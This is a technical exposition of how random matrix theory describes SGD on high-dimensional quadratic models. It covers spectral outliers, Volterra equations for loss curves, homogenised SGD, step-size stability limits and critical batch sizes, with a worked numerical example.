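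The bulk of C can contain several distinct eigenvalues. In an example from Bai and Yao, a third of the population eigenvalues equal 1, a third equal 4 and a third equal 10, with r = 0.3. The non-zero sample eigenvalues then form two bands, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00, because sampling noise merges the groups at 4 and 10. A population spike above these groups must exceed 13.19 to produce an outlier. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) extends the theory to low-rank additive and multiplicative perturbations of a random matrix with almost any bulk. If there is a single spike below the threshold and the bulk edge is typical, the overlap of the top eigenvector with the spike direction again tends to zero.

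### Finite data and the running example

Suppose the running example's ten eigenvalues of 50 and 9,990 eigenvalues of 0.05 belong to the population covariance, and SGD trains on 20,000 examples, so r = 0.5. Multiplying the Marchenko–Pastur edges by 0.05 gives a sample bulk from 0.0043 to 0.146. A single spike of 50 would move only to 50.025. With ten equal spikes, the sample eigenvalues also spread out at finite n, from roughly 48 to 52. The ten sample eigenvectors still span almost the same subspace as the true spike directions, with a squared overlap of about 0.9995.

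For gradient descent, the largest stable step size falls only from 0.04 to about 0.038, but the slowest modes change much more. At a step size of 0.001, the squared error in a population bulk mode takes 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, while the slowest sample mode takes about 117,000. Finite data therefore matters here mainly because it spreads out the bulk, and an analysis that corrected only the spikes would miss most of the change in the loss curve.

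### From the resolvent to the decay of the loss

The resolvent is useful for training because it determines every smooth function of H. If f is analytic on and inside a contour that encloses all the eigenvalues, Cauchy's integral formula gives

f(H) = −(1/2πi) ∮ f(z) R(z) dz,

with the contour running anticlockwise. Replacing R(z) by its deterministic equivalent gives a non-random approximation to uᵀf(H)v for any fixed u and v. When spikes are present, the contour must enclose the outliers too.

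To apply this to a loss curve, let t be the number of passes over the data and γ the step size multiplied by the number of steps per pass. Without minibatch noise, and for small steps, the error after time t is exp(−γtH)e₀, where e₀ is the initial error. The training loss above its minimum is therefore

½ e₀ᵀ H exp(−2γtH) e₀.

Without label noise, e₀ does not depend on the training inputs, so we can apply the contour formula directly. When C = I, any fixed e₀ of length 1 gives a loss of half the integral of x·exp(−2γtx) against the Marchenko–Pastur law. In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette and colleagues use this integral for the initial error's contribution to the loss, and a similar one, with x² in place of x, for the minibatch noise term in their Volterra equation. The table compares the decay at r = 0.5 with the decay when H equals C exactly.

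| γt | Loss remaining if H = C | Loss remaining if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.62% |

The training loss falls faster at first because most of the loss comes from the large sample eigenvalues. Later, the remaining loss comes mainly from the small eigenvalues, so it decays more slowly.

An outlier adds a separate exponential. If the initial error lies entirely along the true direction v of the population spike of 5, about 86% of the squared error lies along the sample outlier, which has curvature 5.63. This component accounts for 0.86 × 5.63/5, or 97%, of the initial training loss. The other 3% is in bulk modes and decays much more slowly. Treating the spike as a single mode would give the right early drop but omit this slow remainder.

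The population loss exceeds its minimum by ½ e₀ᵀ exp(−γtH) C exp(−γtH) e₀. Writing each exponential as a contour integral gives a double integral containing R(z)CR(z′). Replacing each resolvent with its deterministic equivalent gives the wrong answer because both resolvents depend on the same random data. For C = I, r = 0.5 and z = z′ = −1, the correct value is 0.349I, but this replacement gives 0.315I. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) establishes deterministic approximations for such products, including when z ≠ z′.

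### Delocalised eigenvectors

The eigenvalues alone do not determine e₀ᵀf(H)e₀, which also depends on how much of the initial error lies along each eigenvector. An eigenvector is delocalised if its squared overlap with any fixed direction is about 1/d, up to small factors. If the bulk eigenvectors are delocalised, each receives a tiny share of the error, and the random differences between shares average out. If an eigenvector were concentrated on a few coordinates, an error on those coordinates could put a large part of the loss into one mode, and two problems with the same eigenvalues could have different loss curves.

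The rotation assumption of Paquette and colleagues guarantees delocalisation because it makes the eigenvectors uniformly distributed on the sphere, but it is stronger than necessary. For data with independent entries, Bloemendal, Erdős and colleagues (2013) proved in *Isotropic Local Laws for Sample Covariance and Generalized Wigner Matrices* that uᵀR(z)u stays close to m(z) for any fixed unit vector u, even when the imaginary part of z is almost as small as 1/d. This limits the overlaps because, at z = λᵢ + iε, the imaginary part of uᵀR(z)u is at least the squared overlap of u with the i-th eigenvector, divided by ε. For eigenvalues that are not close to zero, |m(z)| is bounded by a constant, so the squared overlap is at most a constant times ε. Taking ε slightly larger than 1/d gives a bound only slightly larger than 1/d.

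Outlier eigenvectors are an exception because they keep a fixed overlap with the population spikes (0.86 in the worked case). A calculation that spreads the initial error evenly over all eigenvectors can therefore badly misjudge their contribution. The deterministic equivalent avoids this problem because it retains the eigenvector directions of C.

### Minibatches enlarge the extreme eigenvalues

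A minibatch is a very small dataset, so its Hessian has larger extreme eigenvalues than the Hessian of the full training set. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, applied outlier theory to this effect in networks. They wrote the batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random fluctuation, assumed that the full Hessian has low rank, and derived the following relation for its largest eigenvalue λ₁:

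λ₁(batch) = λ₁ + Pσ²/(bλ₁) if λ₁ > σ√(P/b), and 2σ√(P/b) otherwise.

Here P is the number of parameters, σ measures how much a Hessian entry varies between examples, and b is the batch size B divided by 1 − B/N for a dataset of N examples. While the spike stays above the threshold, its enlargement is proportional to 1/b.

They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. At several points in training, they averaged the largest eigenvalue over ten batches of 128 examples each. The predictions were within one standard deviation of the measurements, but this is a loose test because the eigenvalues varied greatly between batches. They estimated the finite-size correction at about 30% for this batch size. A second version of the theory, for the Gauss–Newton matrix, fitted better. However, its printed threshold and bulk edge differ from those of the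 Marchenko–Pastur law it relies on, so the better fit is hard to interpret.

In the running example, a single spike of 50 would appear near 55 with a batch of 100, because the bulk adds its trace divided by the batch size, or about 5. But ten spikes are not negligible relative to 100 examples, and random variation among the examples pushes the largest eigenvalue to around 85. This eigenvalue alone does not determine the stable step size for SGD, because the next step uses a different batch.

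### Exact equations for a classifier

The Hessian of a classifier is harder to analyse than that of linear regression because examples contribute unequally. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, treat logistic regression on data from k Gaussian clusters. The parameters consist of one vector per class, and the block of the Hessian for one class has the form

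XᵀDX/n,

where D is a diagonal matrix with one weight per example. The weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. The weights depend on the inputs, so the usual theorems for independent weights do not cover this matrix.

For fixed parameters, they derived exact limits for the bulk and the outliers as n and d grow in proportion. The bulk solves a self-consistent equation that averages over the distribution of the weights. The outliers are the real solutions of det(zI − F(z)) = 0, where F is a matrix whose size is the number of classes plus the number of clusters. Both equations depend on the parameters only through their inner products with one another and with the cluster centres, so a problem with tens of thousands of dimensions reduces to one with a handful.

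When all parameters are zero, the result agrees with the threshold for linear regression. Suppose the data form k equally likely clusters, each its own class, with perpendicular centres of length 1 and variance v in every direction. Every weight then equals (k − 1)/k², which only rescales the spectrum. The matrix E[xxᵀ] has k eigenvalues equal to v + 1/k and the rest equal to v, so the spikes are 1 + 1/(kv) times as large as the bulk. This ratio exceeds the threshold 1 + √r when v < 1/(k√r), as Ben Arous and colleagues found. Their simulations used d = 20,000, three clusters, four examples per dimension and v = 1/3, which is below the threshold of 2/3. The histograms showed separate outliers and a bulk that matched the predicted curve.

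However, an outlier does not always correspond to a cluster. With random Gaussian parameters, the eigenvectors of some outliers can align with the parameter vectors and be perpendicular to every cluster centre. The number of large eigenvalues therefore does not reliably show how many classes there are or what the classifier has learned.

The theorems require the data in the Hessian to be independent of the parameters, as with a test set. In simulations, Hessians computed from the training data looked much the same, but this remains unproved. The results also cover first-layer Hessian blocks in two-layer networks of fixed width with smooth activation functions. The proof excludes ReLU, a common activation that outputs zero for negative inputs, because some of the weights in D would be exactly zero. Within these limits, the equations describe how outliers move when training changes the parameters.

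## Deriving the limiting loss curve

We can compute the loss curve from the spectrum once we know how much error minibatch noise adds to each mode. For streaming SGD on linear regression with Gaussian inputs, we can derive this in a few lines of algebra. The same equation holds for a fixed dataset, but the proof is much longer.

### One step of SGD, mode by mode

The gradient on one example is (xᵀe − ξ)x, where e is the parameter error and ξ the label noise. Write a for xᵀe and b for the component of x along eigenvector i, which has variance λᵢ. The gradient's component in that direction is (a − ξ)b. It averages λᵢcᵢ, which gives the gradient-descent step. To find its variance we need the average of a²b², and for Gaussian variables with mean zero this is

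E[a²b²] = E[a²]·E[b²] + 2·E[ab]² = λᵢ Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ² + 2λᵢ²cᵢ².

The label noise adds λᵢσ². Subtracting the squared average, λᵢ²cᵢ², leaves the variance for one example, and averaging over a batch divides it by B. If mᵢ is the average of cᵢ² over all possible runs, one step changes it as follows:

mᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ)² mᵢ + (η²/B)(λᵢ²mᵢ + λᵢ Σⱼ λⱼmⱼ + λᵢσ²).

This recursion is exact in any dimension. The factor (1 − ηλᵢ)² comes from gradient descent, and the remaining terms come from gradient noise. Since Σⱼ λⱼmⱼ + σ² is twice the average loss L, the noise terms sum to (η²/B)(2λᵢL + λᵢ²mᵢ). The other modes therefore affect mode i only through the loss, so we do not have to track the error passed between each pair of modes.

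The remaining term, λᵢ²mᵢ, depends on the mode's own error and slows the mode's decay by a fraction of about ηλᵢ/(2B). When the step size is B/trace, that fraction is half the eigenvalue's share of the trace. In the running example with η = 0.001 and B = 1, it is 2.5% for a spike and 0.0025% for a bulk mode. We can drop the term when no eigenvalue makes up much of the trace.

### The Volterra equation

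Expanding (1 − ηλᵢ)² gives 1 − 2ηλᵢ + η²λᵢ², and the last term is negligible for the same reason. Each step then changes mᵢ only slightly, so we can treat the number of steps t as continuous:

dmᵢ/dt = −2ηλᵢmᵢ + (2η²/B) λᵢL(t).

If we knew L(t), this would be an ordinary linear equation with the solution

mᵢ(t) = mᵢ(0) e^(−2ηλᵢt) + (2η²λᵢ/B) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2ηλᵢ(t−s)) L(s) ds.

Multiplying by ½λᵢ, summing over the modes and adding ½σ² turns the left-hand side into the loss. The result is a Volterra equation, in which the loss now depends on a weighted sum of earlier losses:

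L(t) = F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) L(s) ds, where

- F(t) = ½σ² + ½ Σᵢ λᵢmᵢ(0) e^(−2ηλᵢt)
- K(u) = (η²/B) Σᵢ λᵢ² e^(−2ηλᵢu).

F is the loss of gradient flow, which has no minibatch noise. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier steps. The noise SGD injects at time s is proportional to the loss at that time, and the kernel K gives how much of it still contributes to the loss u steps later.

Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for L gives a series. Its first term is F, its second is the noise that a loss of F would produce, its third is the noise produced by that noise, and so on. The total area under K, called the noise kernel norm, determines whether this feedback dies out, and so limits the step size. Repeated substitution is also a practical way to solve the equation. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette and colleagues start from the gradient-flow loss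 and apply the kernel until the curve stops changing. For real data, they compute F and K from the singular values and vectors of the data matrix.

If we count time in examples instead of steps, the learning rate η and batch size B enter the equation only through η/B. Doubling both therefore leaves the loss after a given number of examples unchanged, as long as the approximations above still hold.

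### Spikes and bulk in the running example

With η = 0.001 and B = 1, the kernel of the running example is

K(u) = 0.025 e^(−0.1u) + 0.000025 e^(−0.0001u).

The first term comes from the ten spikes and the second from the 9,990 bulk modes. Right after a step, the spikes account for 99.9% of the loss added by the noise. They receive only half of the noise variance, but a given squared error adds 1,000 times as much loss along a spike as along a bulk mode. The spikes' part fades in about 10 steps, while the bulk's takes about 10,000, so over all time each contributes the same area, 0.25.

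Since there are only two distinct eigenvalues, the Volterra equation reduces to a pair of differential equations. If S is the loss in the spike modes, U is the loss in the bulk modes and there is no label noise, then

- dS/dt = −0.1 S + 0.025 (S + U)
- dU/dt = −0.0001 U + 0.000025 (S + U).

The table shows the solution when the error starts at 1 in every mode.

| Steps | Gradient flow, total loss | SGD, loss in spikes | SGD, loss in bulk | SGD, total loss |
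|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 499.8 | 250.0 | 249.8 | 499.8 |
| 10 | 341.5 | 162.0 | 249.6 | 411.6 |
| 100 | 247.3 | 82.9 | 248.1 | 331.0 |
| 1,000 | 226.0 | 78.0 | 233.7 | 311.7 |
| 10,000 | 91.9 | 42.8 | 128.2 | 171.0 |

Under SGD, the loss in the spikes falls to a third of the bulk loss and stays at that ratio because each step adds new noise. Under gradient flow, it would vanish. A quarter of the total loss therefore lies in ten of the 10,000 directions, long after the initial error there has gone. This extra loss also adds noise to the bulk, so the bulk loss takes about 15,000 steps, rather than 10,000, to fall by a factor of e.

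The exact recursion, which includes the dropped terms, gives totals 1% to 2.4% higher than these. Both calculations give the average over runs, and a single run can differ noticeably from that average here.

### Homogenised SGD

The same loss curve describes a continuous random process, homogenised SGD. With time measured in steps, it follows the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −η ∇L(θ) dt + η √(2L(θ)H/B) dW,

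where W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent increments, and the square root is that of a matrix. The first term is gradient flow, and the second supplies noise with covariance 2L·H. Applying the rules of stochastic calculus to cᵢ² gives the differential equation for mᵢ derived above.

Older approximations of SGD by a stochastic differential equation let the step size go to zero, which removes the noise when the dimension is fixed. The stochastic modified equation refines this approach by keeping a small step size and matching the noise covariance of SGD exactly. However, Paquette and colleagues point out in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* that its comparison with SGD has been proven only for about 1/n of a pass through the data, a fraction that goes to zero as the dataset grows.

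Homogenised SGD avoids this because it only requires ηλᵢ to be small for each mode, which a large dimension can ensure at practical step sizes. In the running example, a step with η = 0.001 changes the error by only 5% along a spike and 0.005% along a bulk mode, but η times the trace is about 1, so the combined noise is still substantial.

SGD and homogenised SGD agree only in summary quantities such as the loss. They use independent randomness, so their parameter vectors follow different paths. Paquette and colleagues doubt that any way of linking the randomness would make the full vectors agree.

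### Theorems for repeated data

When SGD reuses a fixed dataset, the calculation above no longer applies, because the current parameters depend on every example. But the same Volterra equation holds in high dimension, with L now the training loss, the λᵢ the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, and F the training loss of gradient flow.

Paquette and colleagues gave the first proof in *SGD in the Large*. They let n and d grow in proportion, with d/n tending to r. Besides the rotation assumption and the exclusion of isolated spikes, they require a step size below the stability limit and a batch size of at most n^(1/5 − δ) for some δ > 0. Taken literally, that allows about 15 examples per batch when n is a million. Under these conditions, the largest gap between the actual and predicted loss over any fixed number of passes tends to zero in probability.

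The formula for F separates the initial error from the label noise. With fewer parameters than examples, gradient flow eventually fits a fraction r of the noise, so at r = 0.5 its training loss ends at half the value expected from label noise alone. With at least as many parameters as examples, it eventually fits all of the noise.

The 2022 theorem in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* replaces rotation invariance with a set of bounds on the resolvent of XXᵀ. These bounds keep any single example, and the labels, from lining up too closely with an eigenvector. The data need not be random, n and d need not be proportional as long as each is at most a fixed power of the other, and the step size may vary smoothly during training. The theorem covers a batch size of one. For any number of passes T and any power D, Paquette and colleagues prove that

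P(largest gap up to time T > d^(−ε/2)) ≤ C·d^(−D),

where the exponent ε > 0 is fixed and C may depend on T and D. This is stronger than convergence in probability because it gives a rate. It also holds for a given dataset, so the only randomness is in the order in which SGD picks examples.

One of the paper's examples, a covariance matrix whose top eigenvalue is a fraction of order 1/√d of the trace, seems to allow larger spikes than the theorem's bound on the top eigenvalue. If n is proportional to d, this eigenvalue exceeds the bound as d grows, so the result can be relied on only for spikes of fixed size.

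The theorem also covers other quadratic functions of the parameters. For the population loss P, with C the population covariance, the formula is

P(t) = P_flow(t) + (η²/B) ∫₀ᵗ tr(C H e^(−2ηH(t−s))) L(s) ds,

where P_flow is the population loss of gradient flow. The noise term contains the training loss, since SGD draws its examples from the training set. We therefore solve the Volterra equation for L first, after which a single integral gives P.

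### How the proof works

For streaming Gaussian data, the recursion gives the average loss, so we only need to show that individual runs stay close to it. Without spikes, each step changes the loss by a fraction of about 1/d. Over d steps, the random parts of these changes largely cancel, adding up to about √d × 1/d = 1/√d.

With a fixed dataset, even the average is hard to derive. Paquette and colleagues first let the steps happen at random times, n per unit of time on average. This leaves the sequence of parameters unchanged but lets them use stochastic calculus. They then track a quadratic function q of the parameters and split its change into a predictable part and a martingale, which is a sum of random changes that each average zero given the past.

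The predictable part includes a noise term for each training example, equal to the squared prediction error times xᵀQx, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of q. The crucial step is to show that xᵀQx is nearly the same for all examples. We can then replace it with its average, and the squared errors add up to the training loss, which gives the noise term of homogenised SGD.

But one quadratic function is not enough, because the rate of change of eᵀHe involves eᵀH²e, whose own rate of change involves eᵀH³e, and so on. Paquette and colleagues therefore apply the argument to a family of quadratics built from the resolvent R(z), with z on a contour around the spectrum. Cauchy's formula recovers every power of H from this family, so the equations close. Paquette and colleagues also show that checking finitely many points z is enough.

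The martingale terms are small only if the parameters stay bounded. The proof stops the process if the parameters' squared length exceeds a small power of n, bounds the martingales up to that time, and then shows that the squared length almost never exceeds this threshold.

### Comparisons with single runs

Paquette and colleagues tested the equation on images using a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. They trained only the output layer, so the squared loss is exactly quadratic and the Hessian stays fixed.

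Paquette and colleagues ran SGD on 4,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 2,000 features and a small ridge penalty. They did one run at each of several step sizes. The predicted curves matched both the training loss and the test loss, although the images are not Gaussian.

Paquette and colleagues ran a larger test on about a million images of cars and planes from CIFAR-5M, a synthetic image dataset, using d = 6,000 features. They varied the number of training examples and again compared single runs with the theory, whose predictions matched for both finite datasets and streaming. At a given number of steps, the training loss rose towards the streaming curve as the dataset grew, while the population loss generally fell towards it.

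They also proved that the multi-pass equations converge to the streaming ones as the dataset grows with the number of steps held fixed. The two should stop agreeing after about n steps, when SGD has begun to see many examples more than once. In a simpler test with 2,000-dimensional Gaussian data, the population loss of multi-pass SGD fell and then rose as the model overfitted, which streaming SGD does not do.

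These comparisons are better evidence for the dynamics than for the ability to predict loss curves in advance. For the image data, the curves used the measured spectrum of the features, so the comparison did not test whether the spectrum could be predicted. The trained models were also linear in their parameters, so the results are weak evidence about networks whose features change.

### Noise does not improve the population loss

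Some researchers attribute the good performance of SGD on new data to its noise, which they believe acts as implicit regularisation, an unplanned preference for solutions that generalise well. On a convex quadratic training loss, it cannot have this effect on average. The gradient is linear in the parameters, so noise with mean zero leaves their average path on gradient flow. If the population loss is convex, its average over a spread of parameters is at least its value at their average. Hence, as Paquette and colleagues show,

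E[P(θₜ)] ≥ P_flow(t) at every time t.

The same reasoning applies to SGD in any dimension if we compare it with gradient descent at the same step size, as Lin and colleagues did. It also holds when the test data come from a different distribution, if the loss on them is convex. If gradient flow overfits, SGD overfits too.

The noise often adds little to the loss. At a constant step size, the final excess over gradient flow is proportional to the step size times the final training loss. This excess disappears if the model fits its training data perfectly or if the step size slowly decreases to zero. For streaming SGD with label noise in the running example, η = 0.001 leaves the loss at twice its minimum of ½σ², while η = 0.0001 leaves it about 5% above the minimum.

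The comparison between SGD and gradient descent is at equal training time, not equal computation. One step of gradient descent uses the whole dataset, so with the same computation SGD can reach a lower population loss just by making faster progress. An experiment that finds SGD ahead after a fixed amount of computation is therefore not evidence of regularisation. The theorem also does not establish whether noise helps on non-convex losses, where the noise can lead the parameters to a different minimum.

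### Logistic regression and other models

In a generalised linear model, the loss depends on the input only through the prediction p = ⟨w, x⟩ and its true counterpart p* = ⟨w*, x⟩. Logistic regression is an example. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* derives equations for streaming SGD on such models with Gaussian inputs. Each mode now needs two numbers: the mean square sᵢ of the parameter component wᵢ, and the mean uᵢ of its product with the true component w*ᵢ. With a batch of one and no ridge penalty, they follow

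- dsᵢ/dt = −2ηλᵢ(α sᵢ + β uᵢ) + η²λᵢ g
- duᵢ/dt = −ηλᵢ(α uᵢ + β w*ᵢ²).

Here f is the loss on one example, α is the average of ∂²f/∂p², β is the average of ∂²f/∂p∂p*, and g is the average of (∂f/∂p)². For least squares, α = 1, β = −1 and g = 2L, which recovers the earlier equation for mᵢ.

For other losses, all three coefficients change during training. In logistic regression, α is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of one class. It starts at ¼ if all parameters are zero and falls as the predictions become more confident, which tends to slow every mode. The modes still affect one another only through a few averages, but the differential equations are no longer linear in the loss, so we cannot reduce them to a single Volterra equation and have to solve them numerically. In a logistic regression test with ten runs at each dimension, the spread between runs narrowed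 around the predicted curve as the dimension rose from 100 to 6,400.

*Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, 2025) analyses one pass over a mixture of Gaussian classes. Each class has its own mean, so the equations also track, for every mode, the overlap between the parameters and each class mean. Means of bounded length add spikes of bounded size to E[xxᵀ], so the theory covers spikes that come from class structure. The classes may have different covariance matrices if these share their eigenvectors. The number of classes can grow in proportion to log d if the loss functions have bounded slope and the means are orthogonal.

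None of these extensions allows SGD to reuse data. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) treats that case for generalised linear models and for two-layer networks of fixed width. Dynamical mean-field theory replaces the full system with one representative parameter and one representative prediction. Each evolves under a random force and a memory term, which depends on its own past and arises because training reuses the same examples. The strength of the force and the memory term both affect how the parameter and prediction evolve and depend on that evolution, so all of them have to be found together.

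For linear regression, this system simplifies to the Volterra equations of Paquette and colleagues. Nishiyama and Imaizumi also tested its predictions on logistic regression with 2,048 examples in 1,024 dimensions, using batches of 10. The predicted training and test errors were close to the average of ten runs at several step sizes. But their data have independent entries of equal variance, so the population covariance has no spikes.

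Their theorem also describes a continuous approximation to SGD rather than SGD itself. They cite a proof by Fan and Wang that the two do not match exactly in high dimension, probably because a single update on an example can change the prediction on it by a large amount. The approximation reproduces the mean and variance of such changes, which are all that a quadratic loss depends on, but a non-linear model can also depend on the rest of their distribution.

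## Finding the stable step size and the speed of convergence

The recursion for the modes also gives the largest step size at which SGD converges. Once SGD has settled, each mode gains as much squared error from minibatch noise at every step as it loses by shrinking. Write S for Σⱼ λⱼmⱼ, which is twice the average loss above the minimum. If we leave out the small term λᵢ²mᵢ, the balance for mode i is

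ηλᵢ(2 − ηλᵢ) mᵢ = (η²/B) λᵢ (S + σ²).

Solving for mᵢ, multiplying by λᵢ and summing over the modes gives

S = K(S + σ²), where K = (η/B) Σᵢ λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ).

The noise kernel norm K is the total area under the kernel of the Volterra equation, computed without assuming that each ηλᵢ is small. If K is below 1, the loss settles at ½σ²/(1 − K), which is twice the minimum at K = 0.5 and ten times the minimum at K = 0.9. If K exceeds 1, the average loss grows without limit, even with no label noise. SGD is therefore stable only if K < 1 and the step size also meets the gradient-descent condition η < 2/λ_max.

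The condition K < 1 applies to the squared error. The average error follows gradient descent, so it goes to zero at any step size below 2/λ_max. In the running example with a batch of one and η = 0.01, the parameters averaged over many runs approach the minimum while the average loss goes to infinity.

In low dimensions, a few bad runs can dominate the average loss. With one parameter, Gaussian inputs and a batch size of one, the squared error averaged over runs diverges when ηλ exceeds 2/3, but a typical run still converges at slightly larger step sizes. The difference between average and typical behavior matters less in high dimensions if no eigenvalue makes up much of the trace, because the losses of different runs then stay close together.

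### Exact and approximate versions of the limit

If we keep the term λᵢ²mᵢ, the same algebra gives

Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ) < 1.

In *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, Valeyre (2026) proves that for streaming Gaussian data this condition is necessary and sufficient in any dimension, provided η is also below 2B/((B + 1)λ_max). Engineers had derived the B = 1 case by the 1980s for the least-mean-squares filter, a signal-processing method that uses the same update.

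A fixed dataset is harder to analyze exactly. The stability condition in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) uses matrices with d² rows and d² columns, which is 100 million rows and 100 million columns in the running example.

In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) introduced the noise kernel norm, K, as a more manageable measure for networks. They replace the network with its linear approximation, use the squared loss and follow the prediction errors on the training examples. Ignoring correlations between the errors along different eigenvectors then gives a linear recursion whose matrix is the sum of M, which is present without noise, and N, which comes from noise. K is the largest eigenvalue of (I − M)⁻¹N. Within this approximation, they prove that the loss converges from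 every starting point exactly when K < 1 and the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1.

Either K or the largest eigenvalue of M + N shows whether SGD is stable, but K is more informative. K is 0 for full-batch training and 1 at the stability limit, while the eigenvalue is often close to 1 even without noise because the slowest modes barely shrink. In a simulation with 100 examples, 120 parameters and batches of five, Agarwala and Pennington found that the loss diverged once K passed 1.

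When the eigenvectors are spread evenly over the examples and the batch is a small part of the dataset, their K reduces to the sum over eigenvalues given above. If ηλ is also much smaller than 2 for every eigenvalue, then

K ≈ η·trace/(2B), which gives the trace rule η < 2B/trace.

Both approximations underestimate the noise. The trace rule becomes inaccurate when an eigenvalue is close to 2/η, because the denominator 2 − ηλ is then small. The sum over eigenvalues becomes inaccurate when the eigenvalues vary widely. Both fail when eigenvectors are concentrated on a few examples.

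### Trace or largest eigenvalue

The trace rule depends on the whole spectrum, while the gradient-descent limit 2/λ_max depends only on the top eigenvalue. Removing the 9,990 bulk eigenvalues from the running example would leave the gradient-descent limit at 0.04 but double the trace rule's limit. The table compares the two rules with the step size at which K = 1 and with the exact limit for Gaussian data.

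| Batch size | Trace rule, 2B/trace | Gradient-descent limit, 2/λ_max | Step size where K = 1 | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.04 | 0.00195 | 0.00190 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.04 | 0.0088 | 0.0085 |
| 20 | 0.0400 | 0.04 | 0.0234 | 0.0229 |
| 64 | 0.128 | 0.04 | 0.0339 | 0.0335 |
| 256 | 0.512 | 0.04 | 0.0384 | 0.0383 |

With a batch of one, the trace rule is accurate to about 5%, and the gradient-descent limit is about 20 times too large. With a batch of 64, the trace rule is almost four times too large, and the true limit is a little below that of gradient descent. The two rules agree when

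B = trace/λ_max,

which is the intrinsic dimension, 20 in the running example. At this batch size the true limit is only a little over half of what either rule gives, because a step size near 0.04 makes the spikes' terms in K very large. With a batch of 10 and η = 0.02, for instance, the ten spikes alone bring K to 1, although gradient descent at this step size would remove the error along them in one step.

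Valeyre also proves that the exact limit is never below

2B / (trace + (B + 1)λ_max).

This formula is convenient because it uses only two numbers from the spectrum. In the running example, it is conservative by at most about 15%.

A network is at the edge of stability when any larger step size would make training diverge on the local quadratic. It is at the stochastic edge when minibatch noise sets this limit, so that K = 1. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) test whether language models train near either edge. Agarwala and Pennington found that a network's large Hessian eigenvalues grow more slowly with small batches, an effect they call conservative sharpening.

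### The critical batch size

Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the largest stable step size while the batch is much smaller than trace/λ_max, but hardly increases it once the batch is much larger. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) found these two regimes for models that fit their training data perfectly, and called the batch size that separates them critical. The next table shows the speed of convergence for each batch size in the running example, without label noise. Each row uses the step size that makes the loss fall fastest late in training.

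| Batch size | Best step size | Steps for the loss to fall by a factor of e | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 14,800 | 14,800 |
| 5 | 0.0054 | 3,100 | 15,400 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 900 | 18,000 |
| 64 | 0.029 | 430 | 27,500 |
| 256 | 0.037 | 290 | 75,000 |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 20 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 16 and uses about a fifth more examples. Going from 20 to 256 cuts the steps by a further factor of three but uses four times as many examples. Batches of one always use the fewest examples here, but a computer that processes 20 examples in parallel can finish much sooner with batches of 20.

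The useful batch size is so small because of the spikes. If all 10,000 eigenvalues were equal, trace/λ_max would be 10,000, and batches of several hundred would waste very little data. Adding ten large eigenvalues lowers the critical batch size to 20.

Other researchers define the critical batch size by the final loss rather than by stability. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) analyses linear regression with label noise, a fixed amount of data and parameters averaged over the run. In this setting, the loss depends on step size and batch size only through η/B. With more data, a lower η/B can be better because it reduces the effect of label noise, and increasing B at a fixed η takes fewer steps than reducing η. Under this definition, the critical batch size can grow with the amount of data, whereas trace/λ_max depends only on the spectrum. Practitioners usually care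 about the final loss, so the stability limit is only part of how they choose a batch size.

### What sets the rate of convergence

Below the stability limit, the spectrum also determines how fast SGD converges. Late in training, the noise ties the modes together and they all shrink at the same rate. Suppose that every mᵢ is proportional to e^(−ρt). Without label noise, the differential equation for the modes then requires

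1 = (η²/B) Σᵢ λᵢ² / (2ηλᵢ − ρ).

At ρ = 0 the right-hand side is η·trace/(2B), the small-step form of K. The right-hand side increases with ρ, so the equation has a positive solution when this form of K is below 1. The solution is called the Malthusian exponent, a term from the study of populations, where the same equation describes growth or decline and births correspond to the noise in SGD.

The exponent ρ is always below 2ηλ_min, the rate of gradient flow in its slowest mode. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum Methods on Large-scale, Quadratic Models* (2021) shows that SGD converges at least half as fast as gradient flow when η = B/trace, which is half the step size given by the trace rule. If we substitute ρ = ηλ_min into the equation, each term on the right is at most ηλᵢ/B, so the sum is at most 1 and the true ρ is at least ηλ_min.

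For any finite set of eigenvalues, the right-hand side goes to infinity as ρ approaches 2ηλ_min, so the equation always has a solution below that value. In the limit of infinite dimension, this can fail. If the eigenvalue density thins out fast enough towards its lower edge, the sum stays finite at ρ = 2ηλ_min. For small step sizes it stays below 1, and the equation has no solution. Paquette and colleagues proved in *SGD in the Large* that this happens below a critical step size, which they call γ*. In the units used here it is

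η* = 2B / Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ − λ_min),

where the sum stands for its high-dimensional limit.

Below η*, the loss approaches its final value at the exponential rate 2ηλ_min, where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, apart from a factor that changes as a power of time. Doubling the step size therefore doubles the rate. Above η*, the equation has a solution again, and the rate depends on the whole spectrum, not just λ_min. Increasing the step size further soon becomes counterproductive, because noise then adds error to the slow modes almost as fast as they shrink.

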